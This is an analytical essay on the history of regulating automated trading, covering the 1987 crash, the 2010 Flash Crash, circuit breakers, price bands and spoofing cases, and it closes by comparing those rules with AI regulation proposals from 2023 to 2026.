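Suppose a crash has a 10 percent chance of happening in any year, and a restriction would halve that chance. The chance of avoiding a crash for ten years would be 35 percent without the restriction and 60 percent with it. A decade without a crash would therefore be only weak evidence that the restriction worked, and few governments would wait that long.

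Sweden did have a tax on share trading during the crash of October 1987. Buying and selling a Swedish share incurred a total of 2 percent in tax, yet Swedish share prices still swung violently. The tax evidently did not keep out a worldwide crash, but Sweden's experience does not show whether a tax in New York could have prevented the crash from starting.

Average costs can also hide what worried supporters of restrictions, that market makers may stop quoting when investors most need them. In Milan, price impact rose when the extra orders disappeared, so Friederich and Payne concluded that those orders had been genuine. This is good evidence against the view that fast quotes are always an illusion, but it does not show that the same firms would have kept quoting in a panic.

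### What opponents knew at the time

Most of this evidence came too late to explain why the restrictions failed. When the White House and Congress dropped their proposed transaction tax in 1990, the Swedish tax was still in force. It was already clear that trading had left Stockholm, but Umlauf's study of the tax was not published until 1993. American opponents of a tax therefore had an example of relocation but much less evidence about volatility.

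The financial industry's campaign against the European tax peaked in the spring of 2013, before the French tax was a year old. The French studies, which appeared later, found much milder effects than the industry had warned of, but they also gave the tax's supporters little reason to expect calmer markets. The governments kept arguing about derivatives and exemptions, questions the studies could not settle.

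Opponents of the European resting time had some early research to draw on. Friederich and Payne (2012) wrote a first version of their Milan study, *Order to trade ratios and their impact on Italian stock market quality*, for the British government three months before the Parliament voted for the resting time. By the time negotiators dropped the clause in January 2014, opponents could also have read the Canadian results. But both studies were about fees, so the case against the resting time depended on reasoning about stale quotes, which the London data later supported. This is awkward for the industry as a whole, because European trading firms had warned that fast traders would rush to trade against stale quotes, while in 2016 an American lobbyist for high-frequency traders dismissed widespread races of this kind as "a myth".

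There is even less evidence about Reg AT, because none of these experiments tested the effects of requiring trading firms to register with the CFTC or let its staff read their source code. The commissioners who withdrew the rule had to rely on arguments about cost, privacy and the exchanges' own incentives.

The CFTC had research in favor of slowing markets. Its file of public comments includes a December 2013 draft by Budish, Cramton and Shim, which proposed an auction every second. This design avoided the main objection to a resting time. Neither the CFTC nor the SEC appears ever to have proposed requiring such auctions. If restrictions had failed only because they were badly designed, this one should have had a better chance.

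## The view that the useful rules were adopted

Regulators adopted other rules that have lasted, though they passed over auctions and resting times. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021), a study by the American exchanges and FINRA, lists five changes that followed the Flash Crash. The exchanges revised the market-wide circuit breakers and put price bands on individual stocks. The SEC ordered a central audit trail and set standards for exchanges' computer systems. Market makers also had to stop posting "stub quotes", placeholder prices such as a penny a share, because some stocks had traded at those prices during the crash.

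These rules support the argument that "failure" is the wrong word for what happened. On this view, the crashes exposed particular dangers, such as faulty orders and markets that seized up when no one had a plan for it. Governments addressed those dangers and rejected broader restrictions that would have done less about them. The argument depends on whether the safeguards worked.

### Market-wide circuit breakers

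Since 1988 the exchanges have changed the thresholds for market-wide halts several times. Each threshold is a fall from the previous day's close.

| Version | First halt | Second halt | Third halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Dow down 250 points (about 12 percent): one hour | 400 points (about 19 percent): two hours | None |
| 1997 | 350 points: 30 minutes | 550 points: one hour | None |
| 1998 | Dow down 10 percent: up to one hour | 20 percent: up to two hours, or the rest of the day | 30 percent: rest of the day |
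| Since 2013 | S&P 500 down 7 percent: 15 minutes | 13 percent: 15 minutes | 20 percent: rest of the day |

Rising share prices tightened the early thresholds, as they tightened the New York Stock Exchange's collar. By July 1996, the 250-point threshold was only 4.5 percent of the Dow. The exchanges raised the thresholds early in 1997, but the Dow reached both new thresholds on October 27, during a financial crisis in Asia. It was down 4.54 percent when the first halt began at 2:36 p.m. Trading resumed half an hour later, the Dow fell another 200 points in 24 minutes, and the second halt closed the market for the day. The next day the Dow rose 4.7 percent.

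The SEC staff's *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998) found that the first halt was of little use and the early close was unnecessary. The Dow had fallen by as much on 11 earlier days since 1945, and trading had been orderly. Most firms waited for the first halt to end. In April 1998 the exchanges moved to thresholds of 10, 20 and 30 percent, which were too high to trigger a halt in the Flash Crash, when the Dow fell about 9 percent before recovering.

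The current version had its first real trial in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread. The S&P 500 fell 7 percent on four days within two weeks, and trading stopped for 15 minutes each time. The index came within a percentage point of the second threshold on March 16 but never reached it. Every stock in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and quotes became steadier afterward.

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts seemed to have calmed the market without doing harm. Its advisers knew the events at first hand because they came from firms that trade heavily, including Citadel Securities, Jane Street and Virtu. But the exchanges were judging their own system, and there was no similar market without halts to compare it with. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT interviewed for Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, however, saw "no obvious signs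 of market dysfunction" before the halts and thought the market would probably have been fine without them.

### Whether an approaching halt speeds up selling

When Ruder opposed automatic halts in 1988, he feared a rush to sell that economists call the magnet effect. A circuit breaker might cause the panic it is meant to stop, because investors do not want to be stuck with their shares during a halt while news keeps arriving.

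October 1997 gave mixed evidence of a magnet effect, in which prices fall faster as they near the threshold for a halt. Between the two halts, S&P 500 stocks fell by 0.10 percent a minute, compared with 0.03 percent in the hour and a half before the first halt and 0.01 percent that morning. Nearly all the firms that SEC staff interviewed blamed the approaching second threshold. But the fall did not accelerate steadily, and the staff thought one event could not settle the question. They saw less sign of a magnet effect before the first halt. At 1:59 p.m. the Dow had come within seven points of the first threshold and then recovered about 70 points.

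Halts are too rare to study in large numbers, so Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, examined how trading changes as the market approaches the threshold for a halt, whether or not it gets there. They used transactions in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. As the market neared the threshold, volatility rose at an increasing rate, further falls became more likely, and trading increased, as their model predicted. Bad news can produce some of the same pattern without a circuit breaker, so the conclusion that circuit breakers contribute to it depends partly on the model. In that model, halts can still leave investors better off when much of the trading is irrational speculation.

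By contrast, research by WFE, the trade body for the world's exchanges, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts of March 2020. It also noted that the index kept falling after each halt. This is some evidence against a magnet effect, since selling caused only by fear of a halt should reverse afterward. However, three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, so there was little trading before them to examine.

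China's experience was much worse. On January 1, 2016, after a crash the previous summer, the country introduced a circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes when its main index fell 5 percent and closed the market for the day when it fell 7 percent. The market closed early on January 4. On January 7, the index reached the 7 percent threshold within minutes of trading resuming after the first halt, and the whole session lasted less than half an hour. Regulators suspended the circuit breaker that night. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts had delayed price adjustment and added to volatility.

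Chen thinks the thresholds were too tight for a market as volatile as China's. The second threshold was probably also too close to the first. Once trading resumed after a 5 percent fall, a further fall of 2 points would close the market until the next day, so investors had a strong reason to sell at once. New York's thresholds in October 1997 had a similar flaw. The current American thresholds are 6 and 7 points apart, and only the last closes the market for the day.

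A halt cannot make buyers think that shares are cheap. South Korea's thresholds of 8, 15 and 20 percent are wider still, but they have not kept halts rare. Trading in Seoul stopped for 20 minutes on July 28, 2026, again the next day, and again on October 15, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026), The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) and Silva's *How Kospi Circuit Breakers Halt Trading* (2026).

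### Price bands on single stocks

In the Flash Crash, about 14 percent of securities fell at least 10 percent within a few minutes. A market-wide halt would have been a crude remedy for that, whereas price bands apply to one stock at a time. For a large company, the band usually extends 5 percent above and below the average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $50, nobody can trade the stock below $47.50 or above $52.50. If quotes stay at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes.

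The hardest test came on August 24, 2015. The Dow fell more than 1,000 points soon after the opening, but the S&P 500 did not fall far enough to halt the whole market. The price bands paused trading almost 1,300 times in fewer than 500 securities. Most of these were exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of stocks. When stocks in a fund's basket were not trading, market makers could not tell what the fund was worth, and some funds sold for far less than the value of their holdings.

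Part of the trouble came from the bands' design. They were twice as wide for the first 15 minutes of the day and narrowed at 9:45, just as prices were recovering. Trading firms told the SEC that the narrowing had kept prices from adjusting. More than a fifth of all pauses and near-pauses happened in the five minutes after it. The SEC (2019) approved the exchanges' proposal to drop the wider opening bands and make the system permanent, after receiving three comment letters, all in favor. One carried the names of Citadel Securities, Virtu and Jane Street, along with large fund managers such as Vanguard.

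In May 2026 the exchanges proposed extending the protection to overnight trading, which they expected to begin on December 6. Nasdaq's *Twenty-Seventh Amendment of the Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2026) describes bands based on two prices, the official close and the last sale before 7:45 p.m. If a stock closed at $50 and last sold at $52 before 7:45 p.m., it could trade overnight between $40, 20 percent below the lower price, and $62.40, 20 percent above the higher one.

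### Order checks and cut-off switches

The market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, is meant to catch errors before they reach an exchange. Some brokers had let high-speed traders send orders under the broker's name without any checks. The rule makes the broker responsible for automatic controls that reject an order if it is too large, too far from the market price, or beyond a preset credit limit. Brokers must also check the orders they place for themselves.

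Knight Capital's trading system failed about a year after brokers had to comply with the SEC's rule. The firm had installed new software on seven of its eight servers. On the eighth, the instruction meant for the new software activated an abandoned program, which kept sending orders after customers had received their shares. On August 1, 2012, while handling 212 customer orders, Knight made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. It had set limits on its capital but had not connected them to anything that would stop its computers from trading. The SEC fined Knight $12 million the following year, in its first case under the rule.

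The case shows that a rule requiring controls does little good if a firm installs weak ones. It also shows that responding quickly matters. If the losses had built up evenly, cutting off the faulty server after five minutes would have saved Knight about $400 million. Exchanges later offered switches that cancel all of a firm's open orders and block new ones, and MiFID II requires trading firms and exchanges in Europe to have them.

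Citigroup's accident in May 2022 is a somewhat more encouraging example. British regulators found that a trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares had entered an order to sell $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of the order but let the other $189 billion through to a program that sold in stages. The trader canceled the order after $1.4 billion of sales. A simple limit on order size would have blocked the whole order.

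### The audit trail and the ban on spoofing

SEC and CFTC staff took almost five months to publish their findings on the Flash Crash, partly because no single record showed who had sent which orders. In 2012 the SEC told the exchanges and FINRA to build one, the Consolidated Audit Trail. It tracks every order in American stocks and options from the moment a broker receives it until it is executed or cancelled. Brokers did not begin reporting to it until 2020.

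The audit trail does not slow or stop trades, but it has run into more trouble than any of the other safeguards. Its annual cost grew from an estimated $55.8 million to more than $248 million, according to Katten's *The CAT's Ninth Life*. Citadel Securities and a brokers' association sued over who should pay, and in July 2025 a federal appeals court found the SEC's funding plan "arbitrary and capricious", as Bloomberg Law's *Market Surveillance Tool in Jeopardy After Citadel Win* (2025) reported. The SEC has since stopped collecting customers' personal information, and in April 2026 it asked the public whether to abolish the system.

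In November the SEC proposed instead to take over the trail from the exchanges and fund it with money from Congress. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) lists Citadel, Nasdaq and Cboe among the supporters of public funding. The plan would require most firms' clocks to be accurate to within 50 milliseconds. That is thousands of times longer than the typical winning margin in the London races, so brokers' time stamps could not show which of two fast firms acted first.

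Unlike the other rules, the ban on spoofing prohibits a practice outright. A spoofer who wants to buy a futures contract cheaply posts large offers to sell just above the market price. Other traders conclude that the price is about to fall and lower their own offers. The spoofer then buys from them and cancels the large orders. Congress banned spoofing in futures markets in 2010, defining it as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution.

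Honest market makers also cancel most of their orders, so prosecutors have to prove intent. In the first criminal trial, in 2015, they showed that about 36 percent of the small orders Michael Coscia's program placed on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange were filled, but only 0.08 percent of the large ones. The program's developer testified about what the large orders were for, and the jury convicted Coscia. The ban on spoofing also covers people who place orders by hand. In 2020, JPMorgan agreed to pay $920 million over spoofing by its traders, some of whom had placed their orders that way. Fast market makers had good reason to want the law enforced, because spoofers often made their money by deceiving them.

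### Where restrictions held

South Korea still uses the sidecar, a restriction on program trading that New York gave up in 1999. The Seoul exchange imposed it shortly before the market-wide halt of July 28, 2026. China and India have gone further in restricting automated trading.

During the crash of 2015, Chinese officials blamed sellers of stock-index futures. From September 7 the futures exchange classed opening more than 10 contracts a day in one product as abnormal trading. It also raised margins for speculators to 40 percent and increased the fee for closing a position on the day it was opened twentyfold, to 0.23 percent. Trading in the contracts fell by about 99 percent from its peak. The restriction lasted for years but became much weaker, as the exchange began to relax the limits in 2017 and raised the daily maximum to 500 contracts in 2019.

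Computerized funds became the target in February 2024, after another slump. The Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges suspended one of them, Lingjun, for three days because it had sold more than 2.5 billion yuan of shares (about $360 million) in the first minute of trading. National rules followed in October. Firms must report their programs before they trade, and exchanges may charge high-frequency traders more. An account counts as high-frequency if it sends at least 300 orders and cancellations in a second or 20,000 in a day. China's securities regulator said the number of such accounts had fallen by more than 20 percent in the first half of 2024, before the rules took effect.

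China thus abandoned a safeguard, the circuit breaker, within days and kept restrictions for years, the reverse of what happened in the United States. The regulator controls the exchanges, and a trading firm has no realistic chance of overturning a rule in court. This concentration of power made it easy to drop the circuit breaker as well as to keep the restrictions. Limits on moving money abroad also make it harder for traders to leave. The government has a political reason to act because individual investors hold more than 200 million accounts, and many of them resent funds that trade faster than they can.

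India is a better comparison because it has independent courts and interest groups that compete openly. Its regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), found that 93 percent of individuals who traded stock derivatives lost money in the three years to March 2024. Nearly all the profits of large trading firms and foreign funds came from algorithms. SEBI then raised the minimum size of a contract and cut the number of weekly options. In February 2025 it also required exchanges to register and label individuals' algorithms.

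In July 2025 SEBI barred the American firm Jane Street from Indian markets and seized about $567 million of what it called unlawful gains. It alleged that Jane Street had bought bank shares and futures in the morning to push up an index, used much larger options positions to bet that the index would fall, and then sold the shares. SEBI said that on one day in January 2024 the firm lost about $7 million on shares and futures and made about $88 million on options. Jane Street denied manipulation and said its trading was ordinary index arbitrage. It deposited the money, SEBI lifted the ban within weeks, and the firm appealed. Because the action targeted one firm's conduct, it is weaker evidence about restrictions than the contract rules are.

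SEBI supervises both shares and the derivatives based on them. In Washington, the CFTC and the agriculture committees defended index futures, but India had no rival agency or committee that could defend the options market against SEBI. The losses were also unusually visible. Olson's theory predicts that investors who lose $10 each will stay quiet, but millions of Indians had lost far more, and some of the biggest winners were foreign firms with few voters behind them.

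### Whether safeguards make the practice permanent

A rule's survival does not show that it was useful. Trading firms supported the price bands, and a circuit breaker costs them nothing on almost every day of the year. The audit trail costs them money every day, and some firms went to court over it. This pattern fits the theory that industry power determined which rules survived about as well as it fits the theory that regulators chose the best remedies.

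Critics go further and argue that safeguards entrench automated trading. In their view, each safeguard makes a spectacular failure less likely, so the public has fewer occasions to demand further rules, while the everyday costs of automated trading continue. None of the American rules described here reduces what investors lose to races over stale quotes. Some safeguards have also accompanied an expansion of automated trading. The overnight price bands are part of a move to near-continuous trading, and SEBI's 2025 rules were meant to let more individuals use algorithms safely.

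It is harder to show that safeguards replaced restrictions that would otherwise have passed. The New York Stock Exchange adopted its collar two years after the circuit breakers, when the public was angry about another market fall. The European Parliament voted for a resting time in a bill that also provided for trading halts. Both bodies were willing to have both kinds of rule, and each restriction was later dropped because of objections that had little to do with the safeguards.

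## Did automated trading cause the crashes?

Governments had less reason to restrict automated trading, and could reasonably rely on safeguards, if it did not cause the crashes. If it did, the case for restrictions was stronger than most legislatures acknowledged. Investigators have disagreed about both the 1987 and 2010 crashes, partly because some asked what started the fall in prices and others asked what made it so deep.

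### Starting a fall and amplifying it

Suppose bad news justifies a 5 percent fall in share prices, but every fall makes some funds sell automatically, which causes another fall half as large. The first 5 percent leads to another 2.5 percent, then 1.25, and so on, until the total approaches 10 percent. The news started the decline, and the automatic selling doubled it. If each fall led to another four-fifths as large, the same news would bring prices down by 25 percent.

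A fund that sells automatically can make such a fall much worse without having started it, so the fund and its critics can both be right about its role.

People can also sell automatically without a computer. In *October 19* (1988), Joseph Grundfest, an SEC commissioner during the 1987 crash, compares portfolio insurance to the stop-loss order, an old instruction to sell once the price drops to a set level. An investor with $3 million in shares when the Dow is at 2,500 might sell a third at 2,400, a third at 2,300 and the rest at 2,200. Markets also plunged and rebounded before program trading existed. *High-Frequency Trading* (Korsmo, 2014) gives the example of May 28, 1962, when the market lost 5.7 percent, then gained 4.7 percent the next day. A crash in a computerized market is therefore weak evidence that computers were to blame, unless someone can show that they made it faster or deeper.

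### October 19, 1987

The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms thought the decline started with news of an unexpectedly high trade deficit, which pushed up interest rates, and of a tax bill in Congress that threatened corporate takeovers. It blamed the depth of the crash largely on "mechanical, price-insensitive selling". On October 19, three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of stock, and three sold futures equivalent to another $2.8 billion. A few mutual funds sold about $900 million of stock. Hedge funds and other traders also sold because they expected these institutions to keep selling.

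The insurers' $2 billion was less than a tenth of the stock traded on the New York Stock Exchange that day. Ruder told Congress in March 1988 that, by SEC staff's count, all program selling, including index arbitrage, came to 14.7 percent of the exchange's volume. But the selling came in bursts. Between 1 and 2 p.m., portfolio insurance and index arbitrage made up more than 40 percent of trading in S&P 500 stocks, and more than 60 percent in three ten-minute periods. Volume also understates the effect of a seller who will accept any price.

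The SEC staff concluded that no single factor caused the fall, but that program selling had been "a significant factor in accelerating and exacerbating" it. They attributed the plunge in the last hour mainly to panic selling in many stocks and a lack of buyers. Program trading may also have contributed, because futures were priced so far below the shares that potential buyers expected more selling and held back.

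Other inquiries reached different conclusions, as the law professor Roberta Karmel described in an article that Grundfest reprinted.

| Inquiry | Conclusion about futures and program trading |
|---|---|
| CFTC staff | Futures trading did not start the selling, and the data did not support the theory of a downward spiral between portfolio insurance and index arbitrage |
| Chicago Mercantile Exchange's committee | Portfolio insurance added to the selling, but index arbitrage did not play a major role, and the futures market absorbed more selling than it passed on |
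| New York Stock Exchange's study | Futures may have encouraged institutions to count on a quick escape from stocks |
| General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress | Program trading had some effect on how investors saw events, but its exact effect was debatable |

The CFTC staff pointed instead to a mutual fund that sold nearly 17.5 million shares in the first half hour, though they also singled out sales by portfolio insurers. Karmel, a former SEC commissioner who was a director of the New York Stock Exchange, thought all the studies were biased. The CFTC and the Chicago exchange defended futures, while the SEC and the New York exchange were more suspicious of them. A biased study can still be right, but agreement between an exchange and its own regulator is only weak evidence for their view.

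The economist Richard Roll compared 23 national stock markets. By Grundfest's account, the American market had the fifth-smallest fall, and Roll found no link between computer-directed trading and the size of a country's decline. The sharp falls on October 19 began in Asian markets outside Japan and then spread to Europe and the Americas. Roll concluded that a basic flaw in American institutions could not have caused the crash.

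This is good evidence that a market could crash without program trading, but weaker evidence that program trading made no difference in New York. Some of the other markets were smaller and more speculative, so they might have fallen further than New York whatever the cause. The order of events is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the Dow had already fallen 261 points over the three trading days before Asian markets opened that Monday. SEC staff thought American markets had mostly led foreign ones.

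Grundfest guessed that better regulation could have prevented 200 to 250 points of the Dow's 508-point fall, but called this estimate "highly subjective, and easily refuted". He blamed that part of the fall on overloaded systems rather than program trading. The overload left traders unsure of current prices and of whether their orders had gone through, so many stopped trading.

Grundfest also thought that a restriction might have made portfolio insurance more dangerous. Exchange rules that the SEC had approved limited how many index options one institution could hold, so large funds had to use portfolio insurance instead of protecting themselves with put options, which give the holder the right to sell at a set price. When many funds want protection, the price of put options rises, which warns other investors. Portfolio insurance gives no such warning, because nobody else can see the sales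 that a fund plans to make.

To settle the argument, investigators would need to know whether other investors usually sold before or after the insurers. They would have to identify who placed every stock order and when, then match those orders with the futures records. The stock exchanges' records named only brokers, so nobody can now do this fully. Even complete records would not show why people sold. Some might have sold in a falling market even if portfolio insurance had not existed.

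### Thirty-six minutes on May 6, 2010

Investigators had much better records of the Flash Crash. Stocks had been falling all day because of fears that Greece would default. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it held against a further fall. E-minis are electronically traded futures on the S&P 500.

It used a program that aimed to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would try to sell 1,800 in the next. If trading doubled, its target would double too, even if the extra trades were only between firms trying to get rid of contracts they had just bought.

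High-frequency trading (HFT) firms and index arbitrageurs were among the first buyers. The arbitrageurs' trades carried the selling from Chicago to New York, as in 1987. HFT firms prefer not to hold large positions, so they soon began selling too, often to each other. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200, according to the joint report by CFTC and SEC staff.

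By then the E-mini had fallen 5.1 percent in 13 minutes, and the fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1 percent of the number that morning.

At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system detected that the next trades could set off a cascade of stop-loss orders, and paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. During the pause, traders could still enter, change and cancel orders. Trading then reopened with an auction, as it does at the start of each day, and prices began to rise. The E-mini gained 6.4 percent over the next 23 minutes, while the fund's program kept selling.

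Many individual stocks kept falling after the futures had turned. Some traders feared there had been a catastrophe they had not heard about, and stop-loss orders from ordinary investors found few buyers. Korsmo notes that shares in Accenture, a large consulting firm, fell from $40 to a penny within seconds and recovered just as fast. Someone paid $100,000 for a share of Apple, which had been trading at around $250.

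### The fund, the exchange and the fast traders

The joint report presented the fund's order as the start of the crash and described how automated trading then spread and deepened it. CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, defended the fund. It pointed out that the fund had made less than 5 percent of all sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall and had sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising.

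Total sales make any single seller look small, because they include every contract that HFT firms passed back and forth. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues looked instead at investors who mostly bought or mostly sold that day. During the 13-minute fall, the sellers in this group sold about 34,000 more contracts than the buyers bought, which is close to the 35,000 that the fund alone sold in the same period. Other traders would have had to buy the difference, and they did so only at much lower prices.

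Kirilenko and colleagues also tested whether high-frequency traders had behaved unusually. Of more than 15,000 trading accounts, they classed 16 very active ones as high-frequency traders. For each second over four days, they compared changes in the 16 accounts' combined holdings with changes in price. The relationship between the two did not change significantly while prices were falling. The group never held more than about 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb an order for 75,000.

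Normal trading behavior can still do damage when a market is under stress. On the three days before the crash, these firms made 34 percent of all purchases that accepted a seller's price, but 58 percent of the last such purchases before the price rose. They did much the same when prices fell, selling to the last buyers at a price just before it dropped. On a calm day, this makes a small price change happen a fraction of a second sooner. But on May 6, they sold about 2,000 contracts this way shortly before the pause, when hardly any buyers were left.

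Kirilenko and colleagues changed the wording of their conclusion over the years. In 2011, they wrote that HFT firms did not trigger the crash but that the firms' responses exacerbated it. In 2014, they wrote that the firms "did not cause" it but contributed to it. The abstract of the 2017 published version says only that the firms' trading pattern did not change. All three can be true, but a lobbyist and a critic would quote different ones.

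The joint report relied partly on an early version of the study, so the two are not independent. In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) later examined the whole order book millisecond by millisecond. They too blamed the state of the market and the way the fund carried out its order.

Automated trading therefore probably both started the steepest part of the fall and amplified it. But the program that started it belonged to a mutual fund company, so a rule aimed at high-frequency traders would not have covered it. A minimum price in the fund's instructions might have helped more.

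### Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, police in London arrested the trader Navinder Sarao at the request of American authorities. The CFTC's complaint (2015) accused him of spoofing with a program that placed four to six very large sell orders at neighboring prices.

Between 12:17 and 2:40 p.m. Eastern time on the day of the Flash Crash, Sarao's offers made up 20 to 29 percent of all E-mini sell orders, according to the criminal complaint, as quoted by Themis Trading. In November 2016 he agreed to pay more than $38 million and admitted contributing to an extreme order imbalance, the CFTC reported in *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016).

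Sarao did not necessarily cause the crash. His program stopped about five minutes before prices reached their lowest point. He admitted trying to manipulate the market tens of thousands of times between 2010 and 2015, and none of the other attempts set off a comparable crash. According to FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*, Aldrich and colleagues thought it "highly unlikely" that the spoofing had caused this one. Even the criminal complaint described the imbalance as only one of several causes. Sarao's orders may still have made the market more fragile before the fund began to sell.

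The case also exposed a gap in the evidence. Kirilenko and colleagues used records of completed trades, which leave out a spoofer's most important orders because he cancels them. To measure how much Sarao, the fund and the HFT firms each contributed, researchers would need every order and cancellation in both futures and stocks, with the traders' identities and precisely matched times. They could then simulate the afternoon without one of the participants, but they would have to guess how the others would have reacted.

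Many of these records exist, but few people can use them. The CFTC closed its data to academics after Kirilenko and colleagues published their first results. In 2014, the group wrote that other researchers would probably never check its findings.

### How the disputes affected legislation

The staffs of the SEC and the CFTC disagreed about the 1987 crash, so members of Congress could cite whichever official study suited them. Grundfest listed six bills introduced by September 1988, none of which would have banned program trading. One, sent to the committee that oversaw the SEC, would have given the SEC control of stock-index futures. Another, sent to the Agriculture Committee, would have given the CFTC control of options.

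Politicians also blamed the federal budget deficit. Grundfest thought this made little sense, because investors had known about the deficit for years. But blaming it gave Congress and the White House a reason to renegotiate automatic spending cuts that neither wanted. Karmel predicted in June 1988 that serious reform was very unlikely without political change or a worse crisis.

In 2010 the main problem for supporters of restricting high-frequency trading (HFT) was timing. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing in May, published as *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* (2010), before anyone had established the causes. The CFTC and SEC staffs released preliminary findings on May 18 and full findings on September 30, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Between those dates, in July, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response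 to the 2008 financial crisis. The act banned spoofing but only required a study of HFT. Supporters of a restriction had missed their best chance to attach one to a major law. The full findings were also less useful to them because the staffs' account of the crash began with a mutual fund's sell order.

Many people blamed automated trading before the findings came out. In a survey that June, more than 80 percent of American financial advisers who served ordinary investors named overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading as a primary cause of the day's volatility. Some people called for a ban.

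In the 2010 flash crash, prices recovered within about 20 minutes and the exchanges canceled the worst trades, so few voters had lasting losses. After the 1987 crash, the market took nearly two years to regain its earlier high. The quick recovery probably made it easier for Congress to do nothing in 2010, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Congress did not restrict program trading during the slow recovery after 1987 either.

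Uncertainty about what caused the crashes hindered restrictions more than safeguards. To justify a ban or a speed limit, a legislator has to show that a particular kind of trading does harm, and the firms involved can blame someone else. The five-second trading pause in Chicago worked without anyone knowing who was selling or why.

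## AI rules from 2023 to 2026 beside the trading record

Since 2023, legislators and campaigners have proposed rules for artificial intelligence (AI) much like those once proposed for automated trading. Most attempts to slow AI nationwide have stalled, while several laws requiring companies to report on its dangers have passed. Exceptions include a federal order that took two leading AI models off the market for nearly three weeks. AI regulation and trading regulation overlapped in 2023, when the SEC proposed a rule on how brokers and advisers use AI with their customers.

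### The SEC's proposal on predictive data analytics

Suppose a trading app earns money whenever a customer trades, and its software learns which messages make each customer trade more often. The firm may then profit at the customer's expense, even if nobody intended it. In July 2023 the SEC (2023) proposed requiring brokers and investment advisers to look for such conflicts of interest in the technology they use with investors. Firms would have had to eliminate each conflict or neutralize its effect, not just disclose it to the customer, and keep records of how they did so.

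The proposal was formally a safeguard, because a firm could keep using AI once it had dealt with the conflicts. Hester Peirce, a Republican commissioner, thought it would restrict AI in practice. In *Through the Looking Glass* (Peirce, 2023), she called it "banning technologies we do not like" and pointed to the SEC's admission that some firms might give up automated advice because of the cost of complying. A firm that could not explain how its model reached a recommendation might also have had to change the model or stop using it.

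The definition was broad enough to cover any method that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs investment-related behaviors or outcomes". Critics correctly complained that this included spreadsheets. In its own explanation, the SEC gave the example of a spreadsheet that uses past returns to recommend a mix of investments.

*Using Technology to Benefit Markets and Investors* (MacGregor, Ponchione and colleagues, 2023) reports that the SEC received nearly 100 submissions, mostly from firms and trade groups that strongly opposed the rule. MacGregor is a lawyer for SIFMA, the securities industry's main trade association, which argued that existing rules already covered conflicts of interest and that the SEC had shown no evidence of harm. The hedge funds' association objected that the rule would treat pension funds and endowments like inexperienced savers, according to *SEC Urged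 to Withdraw Predictive Data Analytics Proposal* (Markets Media, 2023). A joint letter published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce questioned whether the SEC had the legal power to adopt the rule. Four Republican members of Congress told the SEC to "seek explicit authority from Congress" if it wanted to regulate technology, according to *Wagner, Hill, Hagerty, Rounds Slam SEC’s Predictive Data Proposal* (Office of Congresswoman Ann Wagner, 2023). A broad definition had brought the SEC more opponents, as it had with the dealer rule.

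Gary Gensler, the SEC's chair, also feared that many firms would come to rely on the same AI model and all sell at once. In *Selling Spirals*, Frazier (2024) compared this danger to the Flash Crash and thought the proposal might reduce firms' reliance on algorithms. Frazier considered a ban on trading algorithms "off the table" because the whole industry used them. The proposal was poorly suited to this danger, however, because it was a rule on conflicts of interest, and two advisers with no conflicts could use the same model, comply fully, and still sell at the same moment.

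The SEC never voted on a final version. It withdrew this proposal and 13 others under new leadership in June 2025, according to its *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025). An association of retirement insurers that had lobbied against the rule welcomed the decision, according to 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*. Reg AT, the CFTC's plan to supervise automated trading, had ended similarly, after the party in power changed and before anyone could measure the plan's effects.

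### AI measures by kind and outcome

The outcomes below are as of early December 2026.

| Kind | Measure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibit or slow | Six-month pause in training the most powerful models (open letter, 2023) | Never adopted |
| Prohibit or slow | Export controls on two Anthropic models (2026) | Lifted after 19 days |
| Prohibit or slow | Local limits on building data centers (2026) | Passed in nearly every vote |
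| Prohibit or slow | Bans on students' use of AI in New York City and Los Angeles (2026) | Announced by both school districts |
| Tax | None among the leading federal bills | |
| License and inspect | Federal review of new models before release (2026) | In use, under rules the government has not published |
| License and inspect | EU duties for high-risk AI systems | Enacted, then postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
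| License and inspect | SAFE AI Act and MONITOR Act (2026) | Before Congress |
| Contain and report | SEC proposal on predictive data analytics (2023) | Withdrawn in 2025 |
| Contain and report | California's SB 1047 (2024) | Vetoed |
| Contain and report | State laws in California, New York and Illinois | Enacted |
| Contain and report | FRONTIER Act (2026) | Before Congress |

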